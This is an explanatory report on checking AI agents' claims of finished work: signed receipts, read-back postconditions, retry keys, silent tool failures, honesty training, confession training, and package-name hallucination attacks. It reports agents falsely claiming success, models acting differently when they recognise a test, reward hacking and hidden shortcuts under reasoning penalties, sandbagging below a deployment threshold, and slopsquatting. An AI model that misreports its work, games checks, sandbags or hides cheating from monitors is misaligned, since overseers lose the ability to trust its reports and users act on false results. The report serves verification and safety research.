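| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a fact | 82.3% |
| Invented source | 78.4% |

These figures don't fit the headline result. Each kind of error appears 200 times, so the overall rate should be the average of the rates for each kind, which is 87%. The rates for the four languages do average 91%, but they describe the same 1,200 errors. Basu doesn't explain the difference.

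The errors are also simple. A typical one changes "3 emails" to "5 emails" in an otherwise correct answer, but a real assistant may distort a result more subtly. Invented sources were the hardest to detect because the software has to fetch the cited page again, and that fetch can fail even when the page is real.

The method also depends on the model labelling its own claims. Models followed the labelling instruction 85% to 92% of the time, and NabaOS treats an unlabelled answer as ungrounded. If a model labels an inference as a direct result, the check may not catch it. The software can detect invented calls and wrong counts more reliably, because it can compare them with the receipts without relying on the labels.

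The paper's own reference list misattributes *AgentHarm*, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, to Ruan, Dong, Wang and Pinto. Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote it. The wrong names closely match Ruan, Dong, Wang and Pitis, the first four names on a different paper about the risks of agents. The entry's title and identifier are correct, so only checking the author names would reveal the mistake.

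### When a signature helps

If the runtime stores the receipts where the model can't change them and also checks them, signing them adds almost nothing. When the model cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the lookup finds no match whether or not the receipts are signed. An ordinary log would probably have given Basu the same detection rates.

Signatures are useful when a record leaves the runtime and comes back. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's reasoning, and Google signs reasoning and tool calls from Gemini 3. Developers' software sends these blocks back with the next request, and the companies use the signatures to detect any changes made in between.

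Signatures also help when an agent can reach the log. A coding agent that can run any command may be able to edit files on the same computer, including its own receipts. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts the signing key in a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program removes the key from the settings it passes to the tools, and each log entry depends on the previous one, which exposes reordering. In tests, it rejected all 200 altered receipts. Maxwell warns that if the key is in a file, the signing program needs its own user account or container to keep the agent from reading the key.

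Someone who distrusts the operator has no reason to trust an HMAC, because the operator holds the key and could sign a false record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving the call sign the record instead. In the publishing example, the website would sign a receipt stating that it had stored the page, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and add it to a public log. This takes the service about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time. The operator can't forge the receipt, but a missing receipt proves little, since the agent may have done nothing or used a service that doesn't issue them. Figuera acknowledges that no services had adopted the system by 2026.

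### Matching an answer's wording to receipts

Receipts are structured data, but the user reads ordinary sentences, so Maxwell's program uses a small language model to find sentences that claim a completed action. It then matches those sentences to successful calls with the right target. It was right on 93.2% of 250 prepared examples.

The program did worse on 60 answers from agents using real tool connections. It caught 25 of 26 unsupported answers but also flagged 13 of 34 supported ones, so about a third of its alarms were false. Six of the false alarms involved tools whose names it didn't recognise, such as `git_commit`. The other seven were honest reports like "attempted X, but failed", which it mistook for claims of success.

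Software can determine whether an action succeeded and supply the sentence that reports the result, so that it does not have to interpret the assistant's wording. This requires specifying what the action was supposed to achieve.

### Postconditions and reading back

A postcondition is a testable statement of what must be true after an action succeeds. In the publishing example, the postcondition could be that exactly one new page exists on the company's main website, with the right title and text, all six sources, the status `published` and access for the whole team.

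Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, write a postcondition as a function $C(S')$ that equals 1 if every intended effect is present in the state $S'$ after the action, and 0 otherwise. For an invoice, the condition must check that the row has the right invoice number and amount, not only that it exists. Someone has to write these conditions for each task, since software can't infer them from the tool call alone.

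The runtime then follows four steps:

1. It sends the page to the website and saves the receipt.
2. It reads the page back separately, without relying on the publishing call's response. To test access, it can open the page from an ordinary team account.
3. It compares what it read with the postcondition.
4. It sets a status, which determines how the answer may describe the result.

| Status | When the runtime sets it | What the user reads |
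|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The page meets every part of the postcondition | "Your report is live as page 48213." |
| Accepted but unconfirmed | The website reported success, but the runtime can't read the page yet | "The website accepted your report. I haven't confirmed that it is live." |
| Failed | The website rejected the call, or the page it stored is wrong | "Publishing failed because the text is too long." |
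| Unknown | No response arrived, and reading back can't settle what happened | "The website didn't respond. Your report may or may not be live." |

The software can insert this sentence the same way it replaces a handle. If the action only partly succeeded, the sentence should include details, for example "The page is live, but it lists only four of the six sources." The model can still contradict the status elsewhere in the answer, so the runtime may need a check like Maxwell's for the remaining text. Displaying the status separately would at least let the user see the contradiction.

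*GAMMA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar system for robots. Software compares each of the model's claims with camera images, then accepts, postpones, corrects or rejects it. If the claim is that the robot has pressed a button, but the button is still visible in every image, the software postpones the claim and the robot tries again.

Checking the result separately matters because many tools report only that they carried out an instruction. In *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026), a success mark on a mouse click means the click reached the intended position. The agent has to look at a new screenshot to see whether the click had the desired effect. If it saved a document, it can read the file from disk to check its fonts and values.

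*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared agents with and without postcondition checks on matched tasks where the tool's response could contradict the real state. The checks reduced incorrect final claims by the equivalent of 40 in 144 pairs (95% confidence interval: 26 to 54). They made no difference for the GPT model, whose reports were already cautious enough to avoid these errors.

### A timeout during publication

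Suppose the runtime sends the page to the website and gets no response within 30 seconds. The website may have lost the request, stored the page but lost the response, or still be processing the request. If the runtime looks for the page ten seconds later and doesn't find it, that still doesn't show that publication failed, because the website may be slow to store or list the page. *RetryBench* (2026) therefore judges both whether an agent's evidence justified a retry and whether the retry worked.

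If the runtime publishes again at 14:05:45 and the original request goes through at 14:06:30, the website now has two copies of the report. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that reading back can't always prevent this. Suppose an assistant always finishes the job within a time $T$ after a timeout if the original request was lost. To do so, it must send the request again within that time. If the original request is only delayed, the assistant sees exactly the same things at first, so it sends the request again in that case too. Let $\delta$ be the delay before the original takes effect and $\lambda$ the delay before new pages become visible. Whenever

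$$\delta > T + \lambda,$$

the assistant creates a duplicate.

Waiting solves the problem if the website guarantees that a request takes effect within some time $\Delta$ or not at all. The runtime can then wait for $\Delta + \lambda$ before reading, where $\lambda$ is the listing delay. If $\Delta$ is two minutes and $\lambda$ is three, it would wait five minutes. But few services document such a limit.

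A request key, usually called an idempotency key, makes it safe to retry immediately. Before the first attempt, the runtime creates a key such as `r-7f3a` and attaches it to the request. The website stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the website returns the stored result instead of publishing again. The runtime can therefore resend the request until it gets a response, which will contain page number 48213 no matter which attempt created the page. If the original request is delayed and arrives last, it doesn't create a second page because it has the same key.

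The website has to support keys and remember them long enough. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), tools remember them for 24 hours by default. The runtime also has to use the same key for each retry. Mansoor and colleagues calculate the key from the agent, the action, its content and a time period, so a retry gets a new key if the period has ended or the model has changed a word of the report. The runtime can avoid both problems by saving a random key before the first attempt and reusing it.

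Li tested these methods in 25,930 simulated runs with nine recent models. The tasks included publishing posts, charging customers and sending emails. When a service had completed an action but its response was lost, the strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the original request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, 74% of runs ended with a duplicate action, although the agent may have sent the request only once.

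Offering keys for every action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry. When the runtime attached the keys itself, agents completed the task with no duplicates in 99% of runs.

The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate. A postcondition that checked only whether the page existed would also have passed in those runs, so the one above requires exactly one new page.

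If the website doesn't accept keys, the runtime should set the status to "unknown" and let the user decide whether to risk a second copy. Mansoor and colleagues' retry algorithm instead returns "failure" when it runs out of attempts, even if the last check was inconclusive. The assistant could then tell the user that a page wasn't published when it was.

### Tools that fail silently

A timeout shows that something went wrong, but a tool can also return a wrong result in the expected format, such as a saved error page in place of an article. A receipt would still record that call as successful.

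Some systems test each result against rules. In an example from *ToolGate* (2026), a weather tool returns the status `success` and a temperature, but no humidity. The tool's postcondition requires a humidity reading, so the software marks the call as failed and tries another tool.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) derives such rules automatically from records of successful runs or from a tool's public documentation. A rule might be that a price is always positive, that an order's status is one of a few words, or that a result always repeats a value from the request. When a result breaks a rule, the software leaves it in place and adds a note naming the broken rule and listing other tools the agent could try. The agent decides what to do next. For `publish_page`, a useful rule would be that the returned title matches the submitted one.

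The researchers inserted faults into 80 difficult tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, and gave them to four models. With the notes, the models completed 90 of 320 runs (28.1%), compared with 35 (10.9%) without them. A fifth model completed 20 of 80 runs with the notes and 5 of 80 without them.

The list of alternative tools seems to account for the improvement. The notes didn't help without it, and restoring it raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. Explaining exactly which rule was broken made no detectable difference, though the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

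In a simulated shop, one model's completions rose from 6 of 50 to 20 of 50 when the fault was an impossible order status, but stayed at 35 of 50 when payments didn't add up, probably because the agent could usually finish the task anyway.

The monitors also miss many realistic faults. They detected about 46% of inserted faults based on real incidents, and task completion didn't improve. In one breakdown, they caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text. These experiments measured task completion, so they don't show how often the notes prevent a false claim of success.

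### Commands that finish without acting

Command-line programs normally return 0 to report success, and many agents take this to mean that the requested action has happened. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be wrong when a program asks a question before acting.

Suppose a publishing command displays the prompt "Replace the existing page? [y/N]" and nobody is there to answer. If the runtime has closed the program's input, the program receives an end-of-input signal and may take the default answer, "no", then exit with status 0 without replacing the page. If the runtime leaves the input open, the program waits until it reaches a time limit.

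The researchers ran 156 such commands with closed input. Eighteen (11.5%) returned 0, the exit code for success, without performing the action. For example, `docker system prune`, which deletes unused data, deleted nothing. Another 12 acted without the confirmation they normally request, including one that created a login key with no passphrase. Seven of the eight agent runtimes they tested close the input when no terminal is attached.

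The program Receipt keeps a command's input open and checks ten times a second, through the operating system, what the command is waiting for. If the command waits for input for a full second and prints nothing, Receipt reports the question to the agent. The report also includes whether Receipt stopped the command and a warning that any earlier effects are unverified. Receipt detected 85% of the waits in one test and raised no false alarms on 119 ordinary commands.

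Five models then attempted 15 tasks in which a question stood in the way of the required action. Each model tried each task three times, for 225 runs in all.

| Setup | Completed | False claims of success |
|---|---|---|
| Closed input | 153 | 34 |
| Open terminal | 158 | 28 |
| Receipt stops the command but gives only a short notice | 162 | 20 |
| Receipt with its full report | 176 | 9 |

The third row suggests that much of the benefit comes from telling the agent what the program asked. The models were all from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, so newer ones may be less easily misled by status 0. They would still need another way to find out what happened, because a program's output doesn't always include its question.

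A model checker, software that explores every possible sequence of steps, verified a simplified model of the rules by which Receipt delivers input and interrupts programs. The researchers tested real programs separately.

### Whether a record is enough

A genuine, unaltered receipt may still not contain enough information to decide whether a claim is true. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, define when it does. Let $e(r)$ be the evidence kept from a run $r$, and let $c(r)$ be 1 if the claim is true of that run and 0 if it is false. The evidence is sufficient for the claim if, for any two possible runs $r$ and $r'$,

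$$c(r) \neq c(r') \;\text{ implies }\; e(r) \neq e(r').$$

A claim of success can be checked only if runs where it is true leave different evidence from runs where it is false. Suppose an assistant claims that the whole team can see a report. The publishing call would return the same number, address and status if the page were visible only to its author, so the call's receipt can't show whether the claim is true, even if it is signed. The runtime also needs the page's access settings.

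A set of records can also be incomplete. To support the claim that all six links work, the runtime can list the six expected checks before running them. If it later has only five results, the claim is unproven, even if all five are positive. Without the list, nobody could tell that a result was missing.

Zhu and Chang applied both ideas to experiments in which AI agents buy and sell hotel rooms. Their verifier gives each claim one of three verdicts: pass, invalid or inconclusive. They considered 12 claims, including ones about the buyer's gain, the seller's profit and whether two groups of runs followed the same rules.

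| Evidence kept | Claims it can settle |
|---|---|
| Final results | 0 of 12 |
| Transcript and final results | 0 of 12 |
| Generic signed receipt | 0 of 12 |
| Full record of each transaction | 6 of 12 |
| ClaimReceipt | 12 of 12 |

The score of zero for generic receipts applies only to these claims, most of which depend on private information such as how much the buyer values a room. A generic receipt can still show that an agent called a tool. The 12 out of 12 result is by design, because Zhu and Chang chose the evidence to fit the claims.

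On 1,392 records from earlier experiments, the verifier reproduced all five verdicts from a previous manual audit. The researchers then committed in advance to 30 new runs. The verifier confirmed that the set was complete when it had all 30 records, and returned "inconclusive" for completeness when one was removed. Keeping the evidence took 9.9 kilobytes per transaction and added 0.021% to the models' running time.

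The rules may be hard for others to apply. When the researchers asked a language model to predict the verifier's verdicts from the written specification, only 3 of its 11 predictions were correct. They treat this result as exploratory because they had changed the procedure after a failed first attempt.

### Test suites and proof checkers

The strongest records come from software that tests the agent's work. A test suite runs a program and compares what it does with what it should do, so the result doesn't depend on how the agent describes the work. Anyone with the same files can usually repeat the tests.

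To show what was tested, the record of a test run should include the exact version of the code, the command, and the number of tests that passed, failed and were skipped. If the agent can edit the tests, the runtime should also compare them with the originals. In *SWE-Shift* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, "strict success" requires that the tests pass and match the current requirements, that existing behaviour still works, and that the agent has caused no forbidden side effects. If the agent had to repair something, the system must also be observed after the agent's last change.

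Even a complete test result covers only the behaviour tested. The coding agent that pushed its changes to the wrong branch had passed all its tests, but none of them checked which branch it pushed to.

A proof checker such as Lean can settle a mathematical claim for every case, while tests cover only some. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof. A runtime should confirm that Lean checked the finished file, that the proof doesn't use `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step, and that it adds no unexpected axioms.

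Lean certifies the formal statement, not an assistant's description of it. For example, Lean accepts a proof that $3 - 5 = 0$ for natural numbers, because subtraction there stops at zero. A reader who assumed ordinary subtraction would misunderstand the theorem. A statement can also be true but useless because its conditions can't all be met together. Someone who understands the subject must therefore compare the formal statement and its definitions with the assistant's description, which is often much less work than checking the proof.

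### Which claims each method settles

The table shows which of the four claims in "It is done" each method can settle.

| Method | Action called | Tool reported success | State changed | Request met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome Monitors | No | No, but can show that the result is suspicious | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues' Receipt program | Yes | Yes, from the exit status | No, but can show that a command is still waiting | No |
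| Reading back against a postcondition | No | No | Yes, if the read is current | As far as the postcondition covers it |
| Test suite | No | No | Yes, for the version tested | For the behaviour tested |
| Proof checker | No | No | Yes, for the file checked | For the formal statement |

A signature makes changes to a receipt detectable, and a request key prevents a retry from repeating the action, but they can't show by themselves whether any of these claims is true. ClaimReceipt's sufficiency test can be applied to any row to check whether the records can support the claim.

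For the publishing assistant, a receipt and a read-back together can verify the first three claims, but they can verify the fourth only if the postcondition describes what the user wanted. If the user meant the report for the public website and the postcondition specifies the internal one, the runtime will confirm a page on the wrong site.

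## What instructions and training add

Handles, receipts and postconditions leave some decisions to the model. It chooses which source to cite for the cost estimate. When a search finds nothing useful, it can report that or fill the gap from memory. When a tool call fails in the middle of a long task, it can mention the failure or leave it out.

A model can also describe a file it never read. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay written by Claude and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), lists the usual causes: a failed upload, a scanned PDF with no text layer, a file cut off at a length limit, or a link behind a login page. These failures often produce no error message. The runtime can count the characters it extracted and put that number in the context, but the model still has to tell the user if it is zero.

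Developers influence these decisions by writing instructions and by training the model.

### Rules about addresses

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* quotes a rule from the early 2026 system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The model must "NEVER generate or guess URLs for the user" unless it is confident that the URLs are for helping with programming.

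This exception depends on the address's purpose rather than its accuracy. Read literally, the rule permits an invented address for a programming manual and forbids a correctly recalled one for an article on tidal power. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, used the same sentence, but by December 2025 its developers had rewritten it in one of their prompts. The new version permits only addresses that the model is "confident are correct and directly helpful for programming", such as well-known official documentation. It also instructs the model to prefer addresses from the user's messages or files, which the old version only allowed.

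The rewrite is clearer, but it still relies on the model's confidence, which doesn't guarantee that an address exists. A written rule can therefore make guessing less common but can't rule it out. Its main advantage is that it also applies where nobody has built a check, such as when the model names a court decision in ordinary prose.

The rules are weak evidence of how often models invent links. nilenso suggests that the prominence of Claude Code's rule points to a persistent tendency, but also that the rule may predate the program's ability to search the web. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) similarly reads system prompts as lists of things models used to do. The leaked search instructions for Claude 4 told the model to omit a source it wasn't confident about "rather than making up an attribution".

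A rule can also demand something impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5 sometimes decided not to cite sources although its system prompt required citations. In many of these cases, there were no relevant sources to cite. A model in that position can only break the rule or make something up. The metal-printing assistant that invented a tool result had a similar instruction. A better rule would also tell the model what to write when it has no source or tool.

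### Fewer rules for newer models

In July 2026, Anthropic advised developers to write fewer rules. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Strict rules had prevented bad outcomes with older models, but they were wrong for some requests and often contradicted one another. For example, Anthropic replaced a rule against long comments in code with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code.

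The article doesn't mention the rule about addresses, so it is unclear whether it was kept. The coding evaluations probably can't show whether the rule was still needed, because they usually measure whether the code works, not whether the links in a reply exist. Anthropic also accepts tighter constraints in "highly important areas", which could include links and reports of completed work.

Anthropic also recommends designing a tool so that its parameters show how to use it, instead of adding examples to the prompt. This approach fits well with software enforcement. In Anthropic's example, each item on a to-do list has the status `pending`, `in_progress` or `completed`. None of these describes a task that the agent had to abandon. A tool for reporting results should therefore also accept `failed` and `unknown`, or the interface will push the model towards a false report.

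Developers still write instructions for the newest models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes guidance on final reports and on how to handle instructions written for earlier models.

### Published standards and laboratory tests

Both companies also publish general standards of behaviour for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec, as Kalai and colleagues summarise it, says models should preferably express uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than give confident information that may be wrong. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Such standards apply even where no specific rule does, as when an attachment arrives empty. They describe what the companies want, so tests are needed to measure how closely the models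 comply.

In one such test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. *Introducing GPT-5* reports that OpenAI's o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI classed these answers as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chart question with no chart | 87% | 9% |
| Question that requires a broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
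| Coding task with an obstacle the model can't remove | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some tasks lacked network access, some had tools that returned errors, and some left important content out of the request. The three tests closely resemble this training, so the results may overstate how honest GPT-5 is elsewhere. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, an outside benchmark of questions that a model shouldn't try to answer, where GPT-5 abstained on 53% of questions and o3 on 44%.

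Training can also change how readily a model declines to answer rather than guessing. On SimpleQA, a small GPT-5 model declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong.

To estimate how often o3 and GPT-5 deceive users in practice, OpenAI used another program to check their written reasoning in a sample of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. It flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive. In a separate validation set, 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of all deceptive responses. If both figures held for real conversations, GPT-5's true rate would be about 2.0%. But when deception is rare, a larger share of flagged responses is flagged wrongly, so the true rate could be lower.

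OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, from March 2026, repeats the deception tests and adds one called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which covers a behaviour OpenAI had already found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The name suggests that a model can use a genuine tool call to get around a rule about sources, in which case the receipt for that call would be valid but irrelevant.

Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but hallucination covers much more than false reports of work. According to the essay that Hetzscholdt published, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples in an outside test. That figure is second-hand and probably comes from a different task than OpenAI's, so it can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 17%.

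### When the model recognises a test

Laboratory results can be too favourable if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, researchers used tools that read the model's internal states. A judge found that in 43% of transcripts the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped one of its choices, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

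An outside experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them into a shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

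In the same experiment, a grading program marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, but the model's descriptions of them were so convincing that peralice first suspected the grader was wrong. The code used slightly different numbers from the ones the model had described, which materially changed what the solutions did. peralice calls the findings very tentative, since the work took only a couple of days, but thinks Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5.

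### Training models to confess

OpenAI has also tried separating honesty from everything else that training rewards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a "confession", a second output that the model writes after its answer:

1. The model answers the user as usual, and training rewards the answer for correctness, style, safety and so on.
2. A further message asks the model for a confession.
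3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.
4. A separate judge model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score never affects the reward for the answer.

A model that cheated and admits it therefore keeps any reward it got for cheating and earns another for the admission.

In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without checking the counts. In its confession, it marked the length instruction as not followed and noted that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words.

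OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all answers, so the share of failures left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

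Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the program that scores it. Cheating then earns more. But once the model has cheated, it can easily show how. Let $v$ be the chance that the judge accepts an honest confession and $d$ the chance that it accepts a false one. Honesty pays whenever

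$$v > d.$$

A model that can prove its own cheating more than half the time does better by admitting it, even if the judge accepts half of all false confessions.

The researchers tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. During training, the model learned to put false word counts in its answers, which made the judge worse at detecting broken instructions. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the instruction.

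The inequality also shows that the method could fail when a false confession is more convincing than an honest one. Suppose that, on a task much harder to verify than a word count, the model has cheated so subtly that the judge would accept a false confession 98% of the time, while an honest explanation is so complicated that the judge would accept it only 95% of the time. The model would then earn more by hiding the shortcut.

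In a later analysis, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to admit that its misbehaviour had caused it to fail a specific objective. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, in which the model knew that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted submitting wrong answers without saying it did so to stay below that limit.

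Confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, and OpenAI describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept. Most of the missed failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions can therefore miss false reports of completed work. The coding agent that pushed its changes to the wrong branch, for example, probably wouldn't have confessed, because it seems to have believed its own report.

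A confession is also more text from the model, so a runtime could check parts of it against the receipts but would still have to trust the model for the rest.

### Penalising what a model writes

Confession training never punishes an admission. A small training run at Google, which was not part of any production model, shows what can happen when training does punish one. The run penalised signs of shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

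Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring system couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

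If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with those features, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. So the model seems to have still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but less often or in fewer words. Someone who judged the run only by its vocabulary would have thought cheating had become much rarer.

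The same effect would distort OpenAI's estimate for real conversations, because the program that produced it reads the model's reasoning. If training had taught GPT-5 to keep deception out of its reasoning, the measured rate would fall without any change in its behaviour.

The result applies only partly to final reports. Developers can leave written reasoning unscored, but they have to score the answer because the user receives it. If the scorer checks only the answer and gives higher scores to reports of success, training rewards false reports of success too. OpenAI gives this as one reason models may learn to lie about completing tasks. Google's result suggests that penalizing any report that admits a shortcut would make the problem worse.

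Unlike reasoning, a final report often makes claims that developers can check against records. They can penalise a report for contradicting a receipt or a postcondition and leave honest admissions unpunished. A model might still respond by making vaguer claims, such as "everything is in order", that no record can contradict. Google's run didn't test this, and it was a single small run, so the size of the effect could be quite different in other models.

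### Whether software makes honesty training less necessary

The best argument for relying on software is that its guarantees don't depend on the model's honesty. Training only lowers the rate of false claims, and that rate can change with the task, the model version or a line in the prompt. At a rate of 2%, a company running 100,000 tasks a month would still send its users 2,000 false reports.

Software can check only the claims it recognises. It can insert the address of source `S3`, but it can't easily tell whether the model read all of that source, considered the evidence against the estimate or left out an awkward result. Omissions are especially hard to detect because there is no sentence to compare with a receipt. Some checks also depend on how the model behaves. NabaOS relies on models to label their own claims, and the smaller model in the urlhealth experiment kept proposing links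 that its checker had flagged.

Let $m$ be the share of answers that contain a false claim before any checking, $s$ the share of those claims that the software can recognise, and $d$ the share of recognisable ones that it catches. If each answer has at most one false claim, the share that still reaches users is

$$m(1 - sd).$$

Suppose $m$ is 5%, $s$ is 60% and $d$ is 90%. Users then receive a false claim in 2.3% of answers. Perfect detection would lower this only to 2%, because the software can't recognise the other 40% of false claims. Honesty training that halved $m$ would instead lower it to 1.15%, if it reduced both kinds of false claim equally.

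Training can also reduce $s$. If developers reward a model for avoiding the software's alarms, it may learn to make fewer false claims, or to make false claims that the software doesn't check. The number of alarms falls in both cases. To tell which has happened, developers need people to check a sample of the claims that the software can't verify, such as a claim to have read a file to the end.

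## When the record itself is wrong or planted

Checking a reference against a record works only if the record is right. Some records accept entries from anyone, so an outsider can add one that makes an invented reference pass. Researchers have studied this most closely for software packages, bundles of reusable code that programmers install by name from a public registry. The largest registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on either, and neither reviews first uploads.

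### Invented packages that someone registers

If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, the installation fails. But if an attacker has registered that name, the same command downloads the attacker's code, which can run immediately. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. Nesbitt (2025) writes in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* that the term came out of a conversation about registries' logs of failed requests, which could show which missing packages people try to install. Attackers don't need these logs, because they can ask popular models many questions and collect the package names that recur, as Liu and colleagues point out in their work on PackMonitor.

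*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first large measurement of the problem. It tested 16 models on programming questions from Stack Overflow and on tasks that another model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The 16 models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code.

Package names are hard to determine from code because an import line names a module, whose package may have a different name. The researchers therefore collected names from installation commands and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task required. They compared the names with lists of every package in the two registries on January 10, 2024.

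The models named 2.23 million packages, and 440,445 of these (19.7%) were not on the lists. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. When the researchers repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, 39% of the names never came back, but 43% came back in all ten reruns, which makes them the most useful to an attacker.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They invented 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, close to the rate for the commercial models of 2024. The comparison is approximate because Churilov took names only from the models' code and installation commands. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' assistants.

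Within six months, people had registered about 1% of the invented names (25 of 2,282). At least one contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may be harmless, because researchers also register such names to protect people. The list of names that all five models invented was accidentally public during this period. Those names were registered no more often than the rest, though the study could have detected only a large increase.

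A case from January 2026 shows that agents do try to install packages whose names a model made up. Eriksen registered one such name, `react-codeshift`, as an empty package. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* reports that 237 code repositories already contained instructions for agents to install it, because people had copied the instructions from one another without checking them. The package soon had downloads.

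In the second case, the wrong names came from companies' official documentation. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a scan of 8,265 files that large companies publish for AI systems to read. Of these, 120 named a package or web domain that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names with harmless packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had run one, and a few dozen more responses followed. The agents involved included Claude and Codex. Checking that a name came from a genuine document would not have caught this problem, and once somebody registers the name, checking that it exists doesn't catch it either.

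### Why existence is weak evidence for a package

Checking that a package exists before installing it adds almost no security, because the installer already reports an error if the package is missing. The check only catches invented names that nobody has registered, which are harmless, and misses the ones somebody has registered. PackMonitor has the same limit, because a planted package's name joins its list of allowed names as soon as someone updates the list.

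A real, harmless package can also be the wrong one for the task. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files, when the right package is `tabula-py`. The `tabula` package exists, but it formats text tables and was last released in 2012.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) found many such names among the recommendations of locally run coding models. A classifier that looked for suspicious package details flagged 179 recommendations, and about half of the names were already on PyPI. The study probably overstates the danger by describing these as squats or poor lookalikes, since one name, `pil`, accounts for 36 of the flags, and another, `taskgraph`, seems to be a genuine Mozilla project.

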